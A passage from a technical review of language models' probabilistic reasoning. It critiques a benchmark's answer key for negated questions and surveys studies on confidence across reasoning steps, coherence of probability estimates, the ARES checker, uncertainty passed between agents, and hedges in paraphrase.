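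This change of wording keeps the logical form but changes the meaning, although Hasan and colleagues describe it as leaving the logic fixed. Someone who gives a presentation at an event normally attends it, so "attend and give a presentation" is about as likely as "give a presentation", which is probable according to the premises. A model that accepts the second version may be using ordinary knowledge about presentations. Opus 4.7 and Gemma 4 31B rejected both versions at least 99% of the time, so they either did not use that knowledge or treated it as irrelevant.

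The wording of the question had a larger effect. These are the average accuracies across models:

| Plain question | Accuracy | Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | 71.0% | Is it false that…? | 58.4% |
| Is it correct that…? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that…? | 56.0% |
| Is it probable that…? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that…? | 56.5% |
| Is it valid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 48.8% |
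| Does it follow that…? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that…? | 29.2% |

Scores differ little between the plain questions, but they are much lower on "Does it not follow that…?" than on the other negated questions. Gemma 4 31B, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored at least 60 points lower on it.

### When the premises leave the matter open

In the benchmark, models answer two questions from the single premise "Savir might be at the party". The first is whether it is true that Savir will probably be there, and the correct answer is supposed to be No. The second is whether it is false that he will probably be there, and the correct answer is supposed to be Yes.

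The premise doesn't settle either question, since Savir's chance of coming could be 10% or 90%. "No" is a reasonable answer to the first question if it means that the premise doesn't establish the claim. But by that standard "No" is also the right answer to the second question, because the premise doesn't establish that the claim is false. The answer key treats "Is it false that…?" as if it meant "Does the inference fail?" "Two people will each probably come" raises the same problem, because it leaves open whether it is probable that both will come.

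The answer key is easier to defend for the step from "probably" to "certainly". Someone who has been told only that Savir will probably come isn't certain of it, so "Yes, it is false that this is certain" is a natural reply.

All nine models with floors above 0.5 had their lowest scores on negated questions about invalid inferences, the group that includes these questions. Opus 4.7 scored 24.8% there and Gemma 4 31B 37.2%. DeepSeek-R1 32B (94.2%), DeepSeek-R1 14B (88.9%) and Qwen3 0.6B (87.8%) scored highest, but they also said Yes to most other questions. A measure that combines this group with the others therefore penalizes a model for saying No when the premises leave the matter open.

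### What "Yes" means after a negative question

The question "Does it not follow that…?" has a different problem. If a conclusion doesn't follow, a person could answer "Yes, it doesn't" or "No, it doesn't", but Hasan and colleagues count only "Yes" as correct.

Linguists distinguish two ways of answering negative questions. In a truth-based system, "yes" confirms the negative statement, so "yes" after "Are you not tired?" means "I am not tired". In a polarity-based system, "yes" goes with a positive statement and "no" with a negative one, so the same answer means "I am tired". Holmberg, in *How to Answer a Negative Question*, describes Japanese as truth-based, Swedish as polarity-based and English as using both systems. Some English speakers take a bare "yes" after "Is John not coming?" to mean that he isn't coming, while others find it unclear. All of them accept a bare "no" as meaning that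 he isn't coming.

By analogy, "No" in answer to "Does it not follow?" should mean that the conclusion does not follow. But under the benchmark's key, "No" is correct only when the conclusion does follow.

In *Intonation, yes and no*, Goodhue and Wagner hold that English speakers can use either word for either answer to a question like "Is Jane not coming?" They found in experiments that intonation affects how hearers interpret a bare "yes" or "no", but a typed answer has no intonation. But "yes" in answer to "Isn't Jane coming?" can only mean that she is coming. "Does it not follow that…?" can sound like a formal version of "Doesn't it follow that…?", in which case "Yes" would mean that the conclusion follows.

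Hasan and colleagues recognize that such questions can sound like requests for agreement, so they compared "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?" and "Is it not valid to conclude that…?" Average accuracy was 52.3% for the first pair and 33.6% for the second. Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8%, and its share of Yes answers rose from 10.0% to 66.4%.

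A score of 20.8% is much worse than guessing, which suggests that Opus 4.7 was using the opposite convention from the key. The published accuracies and shares of Yes answers make it possible to work out how often it said Yes to each kind of inference:

| Question | Yes when valid | Yes when invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, all five wordings | 89% | 13% |
| "Not correct" and "not valid" | 81% | 26% |
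| "Incorrect" and "invalid" | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.7 answered "Is it not correct that…?" much as it answered "Is it correct that…?", with "Yes" for most valid inferences and "No" for most invalid ones. It still distinguished valid from invalid inferences, but its use of "Yes" did not match the answer key.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) supports this interpretation, reporting that a model can change whether it says "yes" to a negative question while the rest of its sentence expresses the same judgment. On average, 97% of models' answers were polarity-based for English questions with a negated evaluative adjective, which would seem to include "not correct", compared with 21% for similar questions in Chinese. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects negative yes/no questions as a way to measure answer bias because it isn't always clear whether "yes" expresses agreement.

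The polarity-based convention does not explain everything. If models always used it, they should have as much trouble with "Is it not probable that…?" as with "Does it not follow that…?", but their average accuracy on the "probable" question is 56.5%. Models may treat "not probable" as a unit meaning "improbable". Hasan and colleagues conclude from the contrast that the difficulty comes from putting "not" inside the question about what follows, rather than from the word itself.

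### The score of a faultless reasoner

We can estimate the effect of the answer key by imagining a reasoner who makes no logical mistakes. This reasoner says Yes only when the premises establish what the question asks about, and reads "Does it not follow that…?" as "Doesn't it follow that…?"

The reasoner gets every plain question right. For negated questions about valid inferences, the key agrees with its answers to four of the five wordings, so it scores 80%. For negated questions about invalid inferences, the key agrees only on "Is it invalid to conclude that…?", so it scores 20%. The two averages are then:

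- When Yes is correct: (1 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.60
- When No is correct: (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.90

A reasoner that made no logical errors would therefore have a floor of 0.60 and rank fourth, behind Gemma 4 12B. Its bias would be −0.30, so it would appear to prefer No even more strongly than Opus 4.7 does. If it also gave the key's answer on the step from "probably" to "certainly", its floor would rise to 0.675, the same as Gemma 4 31B's.

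Its accuracy on each wording, with plain and negated questions combined, is close to that of the best models:

| Wording | Faultless reasoner | Gemma 4 31B | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True / false | 87% | 85% | 82% | 83% |
| Correct / incorrect | 87% | 87% | 80% | 82% |
| Probable / not probable | 87% | 88% | 74% | 78% |
| Valid / invalid to conclude | 100% | 100% | 88% | 84% |
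| Follows / does not follow | 50% | 50% | 50% | 51% |

This comparison is weakened because the imagined reasoner's conventions were chosen with knowledge of the models' results. Gemma 4 31B also differs from the reasoner in places despite the close match, scoring 37% where the reasoner would score 20%. But its near-perfect score on the "valid to conclude" questions doesn't depend on those conventions. "Is it invalid to conclude that Savir will probably come?" is about the inference itself, so the answer is Yes if the inference is invalid, even when the premises leave Savir's plans open.

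### The researchers' own checks

To address the possible objection that some of their valid patterns rest on debatable principles, Hasan and colleagues removed two of these patterns: the step from a conditional to a comparison, and the step from "probably A" to "it is not probable that not-A". Nine models still had floors above 0.5, and none of those floors changed by more than 0.03. When they kept only the three invalid patterns and the four most basic valid ones, ten models passed.

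These checks answer an objection to the patterns, but they keep the negated questions that cause the trouble. In a third check, the researchers used only plain questions and took the lower of each model's scores on valid and invalid inferences. This measure correlated with the full floor at 0.90, and again only ten models exceeded 0.5. Gemma 3 12B dropped out of that group, while Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-5.4-mini joined it. The high correlation supports the claim that many models are biased towards one answer, but the full floor is still not a good measure of the stronger models. Opus 4.7's score rises from 0.57 to 0.87 on plain questions, and Gemma 4 31B's from 0.675 to 0.977.

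The study did not test people on these questions, and Hasan and colleagues call an expert or human baseline the natural next step. It would be especially informative for the negated questions, because if most people also answered No where the key has Yes, those questions would need a new key.

The closest human evidence comes from *Deductive Schemas with Uncertain Premises Using Qualitative Probability Expressions*, in which participants drew conclusions from premises with phrases such as "the chances are high". Depending on the inference pattern, 60% to 80% of them gave conclusions that fit the rules of probability. No more than 20% committed the conjunction fallacy, which usually means judging "A and B" more likely than A alone. Joining two "probably" claims is a different mistake, so the 20% is not a human benchmark for the models' 42.8%.

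### Errors on undisputed questions

On plain questions, Gemma 4 31B correctly judged 97.7% of the valid inferences and 98.0% of the invalid ones without reasoning first. This is evidence against the general claim that language models cannot draw basic inferences with "probably". Most of the other models did much worse. Of the 19 that failed the plain-question check, 17 have 14 billion parameters or fewer. The other two, Aya Expanse 32B and DeepSeek-R1 32B, accepted most of the invalid inferences. Switching off reasoning may have especially hurt the DeepSeek-R1 models, because they are reasoning models.

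The results for "valid to conclude" and "invalid to conclude" are similar. Only six models got more than 70% of these questions right: the three in the last table, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B. Larger models tend to do better within a family. Overall accuracy rises from 54.8% for Qwen3 0.6B to 71.8% for Qwen3 32B, and from 59.0% for the smallest Gemma 4 model to 81.8% for the largest, though not with every increase in size.

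Some better-known models also made mistakes unrelated to the disputed questions. GPT-5.4-mini often did not infer "Savir will probably be there" from "Savir and Ashwin will probably be there". On plain questions it was right only 23% of the time when the question named the first person and 66% when it named the second. Judging from its published scores, Sonnet 4.6 got only about 53% of plain questions right on the two invalid steps from "might" to "probably" and from "probably" to "certainly", so it must have accepted at least one of them quite often. Hasan and colleagues did not test the full GPT-5 model, whose numerical judgments another research group had found coherent.

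### Sensitivity to wording

Models also responded differently when the same question was worded differently. GPT-OSS 120B got 85% of the true/false questions right but only 63% of the valid/invalid ones, even though the answer key is more defensible for the valid/invalid questions. A different convention for "yes" cannot explain this gap, because neither kind of question contains "not".

Gemma 4 31B distinguished valid from invalid inferences but used more than one convention for answering negative questions. Its scores imply that its answers matched the key on at most about 12% of the "Does it not follow that…?" questions, but on at least 75% of the "Is it not probable that…?" questions.

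The names and occasions in the questions affected accuracy much less. Accuracy differed by an average of only 3.4 percentage points between occasions and 0.6 points between men's and women's names, although the abstract reports biased responses "across every axis". For 23 of the 29 models, replacing the letters X and Y with names of any nationality changed accuracy by at most 4.7 points. The largest differences came from DeepSeek-R1 7B, which failed to answer Yes or No to 46% of the questions with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. When it did answer, it was right 51 to 57% of the time, whatever the nationality.

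A program that acts on a model's bare "Yes" to a negated question can take it to mean the opposite of what the model concluded. Asking the model to write "it follows" or "it does not follow" would remove that ambiguity, but would not fix its errors on questions without a negation.

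## Whether models lower their confidence as uncertain steps accumulate

Hasan and colleagues' questions about "probably" each require only one inference and a Yes or No answer. In longer reasoning, a model also has to work out how certain the conclusion is after several uncertain steps. If each of six steps is 95% certain given the steps before it, the conclusion is only about 74% certain. A model that reports 95% is overconfident, even if it judged each step well.

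A model can also end up overconfident because it overrates the individual steps, however carefully it combines them.

### One uncertain step

"There was an accident on the highway, so traffic was worse than usual" is a sensible inference but not a certain one, since drivers may have heard the news and taken another road. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) compares people's and models' judgments of how strong such inferences are. Its dataset, ProbCopa, uses 105 premises from an older collection, each with two possible effects, one more plausible than the other. ProbCopa treats each effect as a separate inference, which gives 210 in total. For example, "A drought occurred in the region" leads to "The crops perished" in one inference and "The water became contaminated" in another.

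Between 25 and 30 native English speakers rated the likelihood of each conclusion from 0 to 100. Eight models (GPT-5, Gemini 3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3, Kimi K2, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4.1 Fast) then rated every inference 30 times in reasoning mode. The results appeared in February 2026.

People used the whole scale, with ratings clustered near the bottom, middle and top and many in between. The models, even GPT-5, rarely gave ratings near the middle, though GPT-5 did so more often than the others. The models' typical ratings were similar to people's for conclusions that people found very likely or very unlikely, but not for those that people placed in the middle. A new group of 30 people gave typical ratings similar to the first group's across the whole scale, so the human ratings in the middle were not just noise.

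The models' ratings also varied much less than people's, and Gemini 3's varied less on every inference. Neither a higher temperature (a setting that makes a model's output more random) nor instructions to answer as various kinds of people produced human levels of variation. This difference is weak evidence about reasoning, because thirty people have different experiences of traffic, while thirty replies from one model all draw on the same training.

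Models' tendency to avoid mid-range probabilities matters more when reasoning takes more steps. Suppose people rate each of three steps at 60%, given the steps before it, and a model rates each at 85%. Multiplying the ratings puts the probability that all three steps hold at 22% for people and 61% for the model, so a moderate difference at each step becomes a large one at the end. But ProbCopa has no true probabilities, so it cannot show whether people or models are closer to the truth.

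Raising the reasoning effort from low to high did not significantly change any model's typical rating on a sample of 30 inferences. The extreme ratings also don't seem to come from overlooking other possibilities. Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the models' reasoning texts and found alternatives discussed in 90 of them. For example, Kimi K2's reasoning about whether someone with a flat bicycle tyre pumped air into it included the possibilities that they replaced the tube or took the bike to a shop.

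### Two uncertain claims together

*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) presents an early test of whether language models can combine likelihood words. The paper points out that if A is likely and B is impossible, a model should not conclude that "A and B" is likely.

They set two tasks in which the model chose between a correct likelihood word and a wrong one whose usual probability was at least 40 percentage points away from the right value. The matching task used pairs of sentences for which people had rated how likely the second was, given the first. For instance, after "A man in a white shirt taking a picture", the model should prefer "It is certain that a man takes a picture" to "It is unlikely that a man takes a picture". The combination task attached likelihood words to simple facts, such as "John went to the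 kitchen", and joined the facts with "and", "or" or "one or the other but not both". A program for probabilistic logic calculated the right answer, treating the facts as independent. Harder questions had a second round that combined the results of the first.

These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Model | One round | Two rounds | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 45.6 |
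| RoBERTa | 63.4 | 63.2 | 53.2 |
| RoBERTa, trained on one round | 97.8 | 81.6 | 61.2 |
| RoBERTa, trained on two rounds | 85.0 | 91.1 | 62.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on matching | 62.4 | 64.3 | 84.4 |
| Two human researchers | 97.0 | 93.5 | 89.5 |

Without fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), GPT-2 did no better than guessing and RoBERTa did only slightly better. Fine-tuning brought RoBERTa close to the human scores. Training on one-round problems also improved results on two-round problems, so the model learned more than a set of fixed answers.

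The results are now mainly of historical interest. Both models have about 125 million parameters, roughly a fifth as many as the smallest model Hasan and colleagues tested, and neither could reason before answering. The answer choices were also so far apart that a high score does not show that a model lowers its confidence by the right amount. Two independent claims that are each 90% likely have a joint probability of 81%, while the weakest-link rule gives 90%, but either calculation leads to the right choice when the wrong option is at least 40 points away. The example with an impossible B has the same weakness, because "A and B" is impossible under every rule.

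Later studies had models give numerical probabilities. For *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a questionnaire that Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election. It asks for the probability that Joe Biden or Donald Trump will win a state, and for the probability of combinations such as "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri". The researchers ran it 553 times in November 2025, each time giving GPT-5 the age, sex, education and home state of one of the human participants. The model used its default reasoning setting and had access to only its seven most recent answers.

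These are the shares of answers that broke the probability limits for "and" and "or":

| Kind of error | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated above A or above B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A or B" rated below A or below B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

In more than a third of their errors, people rated "A and B" as more likely than either part alone, or "A or B" as less likely than either part. Only 0.5% of GPT-5's errors were of this kind. Its errors also tended to be small. On average, it gave Trump about a 68% chance of winning Ohio and a 91% chance of winning Missouri. The chance of his winning both could be close to 68% but no higher, so an answer of 69% would count as an error.

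GPT-5 made the two errors at almost equal rates, and the rates correlated at 0.97 across its 553 runs. In people, the correlation was close to zero. Imannezhad and colleagues infer that GPT-5's errors have a single underlying cause. One possibility is that GPT-5 makes its ratings for a claim and its opposite add up to 100%, as its ratings for Biden and Trump in a state did almost exactly. "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri" is false exactly when Trump wins both, so if GPT-5 treated combined claims the same way, it would rate "Trump wins both" too high whenever it rated "Biden wins Ohio or Missouri" too low.

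Some other models seem to make fewer conjunction errors, though on different questions. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports none in English for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large.

The limit for conjunctions is only an upper bound, so a model could stay within it by giving every conjunction the probability of its less probable part, as the weakest-link rule does, even when the correct probability is much lower. Imannezhad and colleagues also used an exact check that would catch such a model. For any two states, the probabilities of the four possible combinations of winners must add up to 100%. With Trump at 68% in Ohio and 91% in Missouri, the weakest-link rule would give a total of 118%. GPT-5's totals were off by about 0.1 percentage points on average, and people's by 125.

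When two alternatives exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" must equal the sum of their separate probabilities, which allows another exact check. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested this on questions where exactly one of three labels applies. Both systems it tested rated "A or B" below the sum, Qwen3.8-27B by 0.041 on average and a specialised decision model called Jev by 0.137. The figures for Qwen3.8-27B come from the probabilities of the first word of its response, so it could not reason before answering. In about 30% of these cases, it gave more than a fifth of the probability to words that were not answers, which makes its figures less reliable.

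### Direct answers and the sum of their parts

In the pump example, the probability of contamination was a sum, but the premises did not give the probability of contamination if the seal is sound, which was needed to calculate it. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) had models supply every term of such a sum and also estimate the total directly. The direct estimate should match the total calculated from the terms.

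Suppose a report comes from a source that may be careful or careless. A model assigns probability 0.7 to the source being careful, 0.9 to the report being true if the source is careful, and 0.5 to the report being true if the source is careless. These numbers imply that the report is true with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the model gives 0.85 when asked directly, its answers are inconsistent. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so the models could not adjust one answer to fit another.

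This October 2026 study comes closer than the others to testing how recent models handle chains of likelihood words. Some questions gave all the probabilities, while others used only phrases such as "usually" and "most sources are careful". In the hardest questions, a claim was true only if all of its sub-claims were true, and sources of varying reliability reported on each sub-claim. Potash replaced real names with invented ones so that the models couldn't answer from memory.

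The study measures the gap between the two answers in log-odds, which is the logarithm of p / (1 − p) for a probability p. The gap in the example above is 0.47. All seven models ran in reasoning mode, set to low for Grok, high for GLM and DeepSeek, and medium for the others. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model writes.

| Model | Average gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
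| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 1,100 |

For the first two models, the average gap was less than 2 percentage points. Longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps, either across models or when one model reasoned for longer about a reworded question.

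When the simpler questions stated every number, no model's average gap was above 0.055. Six of the seven models also stayed at or below 0.11 on questions that gave purely verbal evidence about which of three faults a machine had. But when the evidence was verbal and the claim combined several sub-claims, the average gap rose to 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. A gap of 0.80 is the difference between 50% and 69%. These figures are rough because there were only about 20 questions of each type.

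On the questions with sub-claims, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give direct answers that were higher than the sums of their parts, as would be expected if models failed to lower their confidence for conjunctions. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give lower ones, so this failure does not appear to be general. On the questions where Claude Haiku 5.5 contradicted itself most, its direct answers were on average closer to the truth than the sums, so the direct answer was not always the one at fault.

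Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to see whether the gaps were stable. GLM 5.3's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap but often contradicted itself in the same way under all three wordings, so averaging would not help in those cases.

A coherent model can still be wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the true probabilities by 0.34 on average, about four times its gap. Some of that error is unavoidable when the question uses the word "usually" and the true value depends on an exact number the model isn't given.

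### Confidence along a derivation

In all these tests, the uncertainty is in the question. When a model solves a long problem, much of the uncertainty concerns its own work, since any step may contain a mistake. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, studied this in four open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4, which has 14.7 billion parameters. They are not reasoning models, but they wrote out their solutions to mathematics problems step by step. After each step they gave two percentages:

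- step confidence, that this step is correct taken on its own
- path confidence, that all the steps so far, including this one, are correct

Path confidence, the confidence that all steps so far are correct, can't coherently exceed the confidence in any one of those steps, because the path is correct only if every step is. If a model assigns confidences of 98%, 80% and 98% to three steps, its path confidence after the third can be at most 80%.

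How far path confidence should fall below the weakest-link value depends on what step confidence means. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps are correct, path confidence is the product of the figures, so six steps at 95% give 74%. If each figure doesn't depend on the other steps being correct, the sum rule allows anything from 70% to 95%, where 95% is the weakest-link value.

Theron focused on problems that a model solved in some attempts but not others. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each attempt without seeing the percentages. In a check on 100 faulty solutions that people had already marked, it found the exact step 85 times. Between 40% and 64% of the attempts analysed contained an error, depending on the model.

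| Model | Step confidence at first error | Path confidence at first error | Path confidence fell by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 95.1% | 1.6% of errors |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 97.2% | 8.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.3% | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0% |

Path confidence was almost the same as step confidence. Theron concludes that the models do not accumulate uncertainty. This is clearest for Qwen2.5-7B, whose path confidence was on average 9.2 points higher than the product of its step confidences. For the other three models the excess was less than 2 points, because their step confidences were near 100% and so was the product. The main problem with these three models was that they almost never gave a step low confidence, so they would have been far too confident even if they had multiplied correctly.

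The percentages were also nearly useless for finding errors. Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off track and measured how well low path confidence picked out those steps. The AUROC was 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.50 and 0.53 for the others, where 0.5 is guessing. Step number alone scored 0.69 to 0.74, partly because this way of counting makes later steps more likely to be off track. But path confidence ought to fall at later steps for the same reason. A model that lowered its confidence by a fixed amount at every step, without checking anything, would have matched the step number's score. Among steps with the same number, path confidence scored at most 0.56.

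Theron then tested whether the models would act on doubt that came from outside. The experiment cut off a solution right after its first error, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. It did the same with solutions that contained no error. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer:

| Model | After an error, marked 95% | After an error, marked 10% | After correct work, marked 95% | After correct work, marked 10% |
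|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The low confidence figure helped every model recover from errors but also led them all to abandon some correct work. Both effects mostly grew when the models were prompted to re-examine earlier steps if path confidence was below 50%. With this instruction and the low figure, Llama 3.1 8B reached the right answer after an error in 32.5% of cases, but it preserved correct work in only 53.4%.

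For three of the models, 50% worked nearly as well as 10%. The number seems to have served for them more as a warning than as a quantity. A plain statement that the step contained an error worked better than either number.

An outside checker could insert such warnings, but they help only if enough of them are correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, a correct warning adds 10.2 points and a false one subtracts 13.0, so more than 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), or 56%, of the warnings must be correct for a net gain. With the instruction to re-examine, the break-even point ranges from about 21% for Phi-4 to 81% for Mistral 7B. False alarms also accumulate over a long solution. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps has a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm in the first five.

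### Model size, model age and percentages

Theron warns that the findings may not apply to reasoning models or to models with 70 billion parameters or more. The four models date from 2024. In the October 2026 results, which cover newer models, the gap between direct and combined answers was three times as large for Claude Haiku 5.5 as for Claude Opus 5.5, a larger model of the same generation. A small model's failure is therefore weak evidence about a large one, even when both are new.

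The success of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 does not answer Theron's question either, because they combined uncertainties that they could read from records. A model that can do this may still miss its own mistake in a derivation, and if it gives the wrong step 99% confidence, correctly multiplying the confidence in each step will hardly lower the result. The evidence suggests that the best recent models can combine a few uncertain claims fairly coherently, and that some small models from 2024 reported almost no doubt about their own steps.

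Nearly all of this evidence concerns numbers. Sileo and Moens had models choose likelihood words, but those models were very small by current standards, and Potash supplied words but asked for percentages. A model that can multiply percentages may do worse if it has to express every intermediate result in words, because rounding to the nearest word can erase small drops in confidence.

Suppose a model can express probability only as "highly likely" for 90%, "likely" for 70% and "about even" for 50%, and starts from a claim that is highly likely. Each further step is 95% certain given the one before. After one step the probability is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, which is still closest to "highly likely". If the model starts the next step from that phrase, its estimate returns to 90%, and this repeats at every later step. After ten steps its estimate is still "highly likely", although the probability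 has fallen to 54%.

Percentages avoid this problem only if they are informative, and Theron's models used little of the hundred-point scale available to them. Hedges in a model's reasoning may be more informative. Pandey and colleagues found that hedges helped predict wrong answers, though in newer models that reasoned before answering.

### Counting only the claims that hold up

A separate program can track the uncertainty in a model's reasoning so that the model doesn't have to. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes one such program, ARES. Automatic checkers often accept a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake because they assume the earlier step is correct. ARES addresses this problem.

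ARES uses a language model to judge how strongly a set of claims supports a further claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Since the earlier claims are themselves uncertain, it considers every way of keeping some of them and dropping the rest, and averages the support over all of these. Take two premises:

- The seal has failed (probability 0.8).
- If the seal has failed, the water is contaminated (probability 0.9).

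ARES keeps each premise with its own probability and treats the two as independent. With invented but plausible figures for the support, the calculation for "the water is contaminated" looks like this:

| Premises kept | Probability | Support | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.720 |
| Only the first | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.040 |
| Only the second | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.1 | 0.018 |
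| Neither | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The products add up to a score of 0.78. In general, where S stands for a set of earlier claims:

score of a claim = sum over every S of P(exactly the claims in S are kept) × support from S

If the conclusion had full support from both premises together and none otherwise, the score would be 0.72, the same as simple multiplication.

ARES keeps a derived claim with a probability equal to the support it gets from the claims kept so far. In this example, the contamination claim's support averages 0.78. Suppose the next claim, "people who drank the water are at risk", has support of 0.9 if the contamination claim is kept and 0.2 if it is dropped, regardless of which premises are kept. Its score is 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.2, or about 0.75. ARES always drops a claim with no support, so that claim can't support later ones.

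Dropping a claim means not using it, rather than assuming it is false. The score therefore measures how well the argument supports a conclusion, so a true conclusion can score zero if the argument for it is bad.

With n earlier claims there are 2ⁿ sets to consider, so ARES draws sets at random. For a chain of ten derived claims, 265 draws are enough to bring all ten estimates within 0.1 of the exact scores with a probability of at least 90%. The "guarantees" in the paper's title apply only to this sampling error, not to mistakes by the model that judges support.

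You et al. tested ARES with two small models as judges, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4o-mini, the latter of which has no reasoning mode. ARES had to mark each step as sound or unsound. The scores below are F1 scores for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over sound and unsound steps. For each type of step, F1 combines the share of those steps that ARES found with the share of its marks that were correct.

| Test | ARES | Best other method |
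|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with inserted errors (PRMBench) | 0.640 | 0.643 |
| Long solutions written by models (DeltaBench) | 0.708 | 0.699 |
| Chains of artificial rules (ClaimTrees) | 0.903 | 0.628 |
| Recipes with a missing step or ingredient | 0.633 | 0.589 |

ARES's large advantage is on the problems with artificial rules, which the researchers designed to contain long runs of steps that depend on an earlier error. In one example, a chain derives "SG" from "AZ" with a rule that does not exist, then correctly derives "C6" from "SG". A checker that treated all the earlier claims as true gave the last step the full score, while ARES gave it zero. On chains of up to 50 steps, ARES stayed at 0.89 or higher, while the other methods fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

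On more natural reasoning, ARES's advantage with GPT-4o-mini was small or absent. The researchers attribute this to such dependent errors being scarce and to annotators not always marking them. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, ARES was clearly best only on the artificial rules. Qwen3-4B often accepted bad steps, and keeping track of earlier steps cannot make up for that. ARES has not yet been tested with the much stronger judges now available, which might improve its scores but might also do well without it.

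### Passing doubt from one agent to another

The same problem arises when several AI agents share a task. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that an agent often hands over an uncertain decision without indicating that it is uncertain, so the next agent cannot tell and builds on it as fact. They call this confidence laundering and propose that agents also pass on information about the uncertainty.

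In *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from November 2026, they test a way to do that. The first agent passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a probability and with some of the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it produces text. When new evidence arrives, a small trained component, also called LProp, revises the probabilities. In one version, the new weight of answer i is proportional to:

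((1 − α) × inherited probability of i + α × probability of i on the new evidence) × exp(ρᵢ)

Here α is the weight given to the new evidence, and ρᵢ is a learned correction based partly on the hidden states. Suppose the first agent gives answer A 0.7 and answer B 0.3, and the new evidence alone favours B by 0.8 to 0.2. With α at 0.5 and no correction, A gets 0.45 and B gets 0.55, so the second agent changes the answer. The second agent could not have done this calculation if the first had passed on only "A".

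The researchers tested LProp with Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B on yes/no questions, mathematics questions and questions that require several facts. The first agent saw private evidence, and the second saw only what it received and some new public evidence. Across the eight combinations of model and test, LProp was more accurate than four existing methods and better at identifying wrong answers, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.85. It also used 61% fewer tokens on average than a method in which the agent writes down its doubts and reflects on them.

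Passing on more than a number seems to have helped. In a comparison using Qwen3-8B, the full method gave more correct answers on all four tests than versions that passed on only probabilities or a text summary of up to 128 tokens. But the component learns from questions with known answers, and it may need new training for each model. It also needs access to hidden states, so it cannot work with models available only through a text interface. People cannot read hidden states, so they still have to rely on what the agents write to know how sure the first agent was.

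## Whether models preserve hedges when they rewrite a text

A paraphrase adds no evidence, so it should express the same degree of certainty as its source. If a radiologist writes that a shadow "could represent" pneumonia, a model should preserve that hedge, and it doesn't need to judge whether the patient has pneumonia to do so. Reasoning can be harder, because a conclusion often has to be less certain than its premises and the model must work out by how much.

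### A single rewrite

Belem and colleagues published the most detailed test of this in June 2026, and the radiology paraphrase described at the start comes from it. They gave five models 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained hedges. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the findings in the style of *The New York Times* and simplified the radiology sentences for a patient. The paper does not list reasoning settings for four of the models, and the fifth, Llama 3.3, has no reasoning mode.

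The study's measure is certainty distortion, the share of rewrites that express more or less certainty than their source:

δ = certainty of the rewrite − certainty of the source

certainty distortion = share with δ > 0 (upward) + share with δ < 0 (downward)

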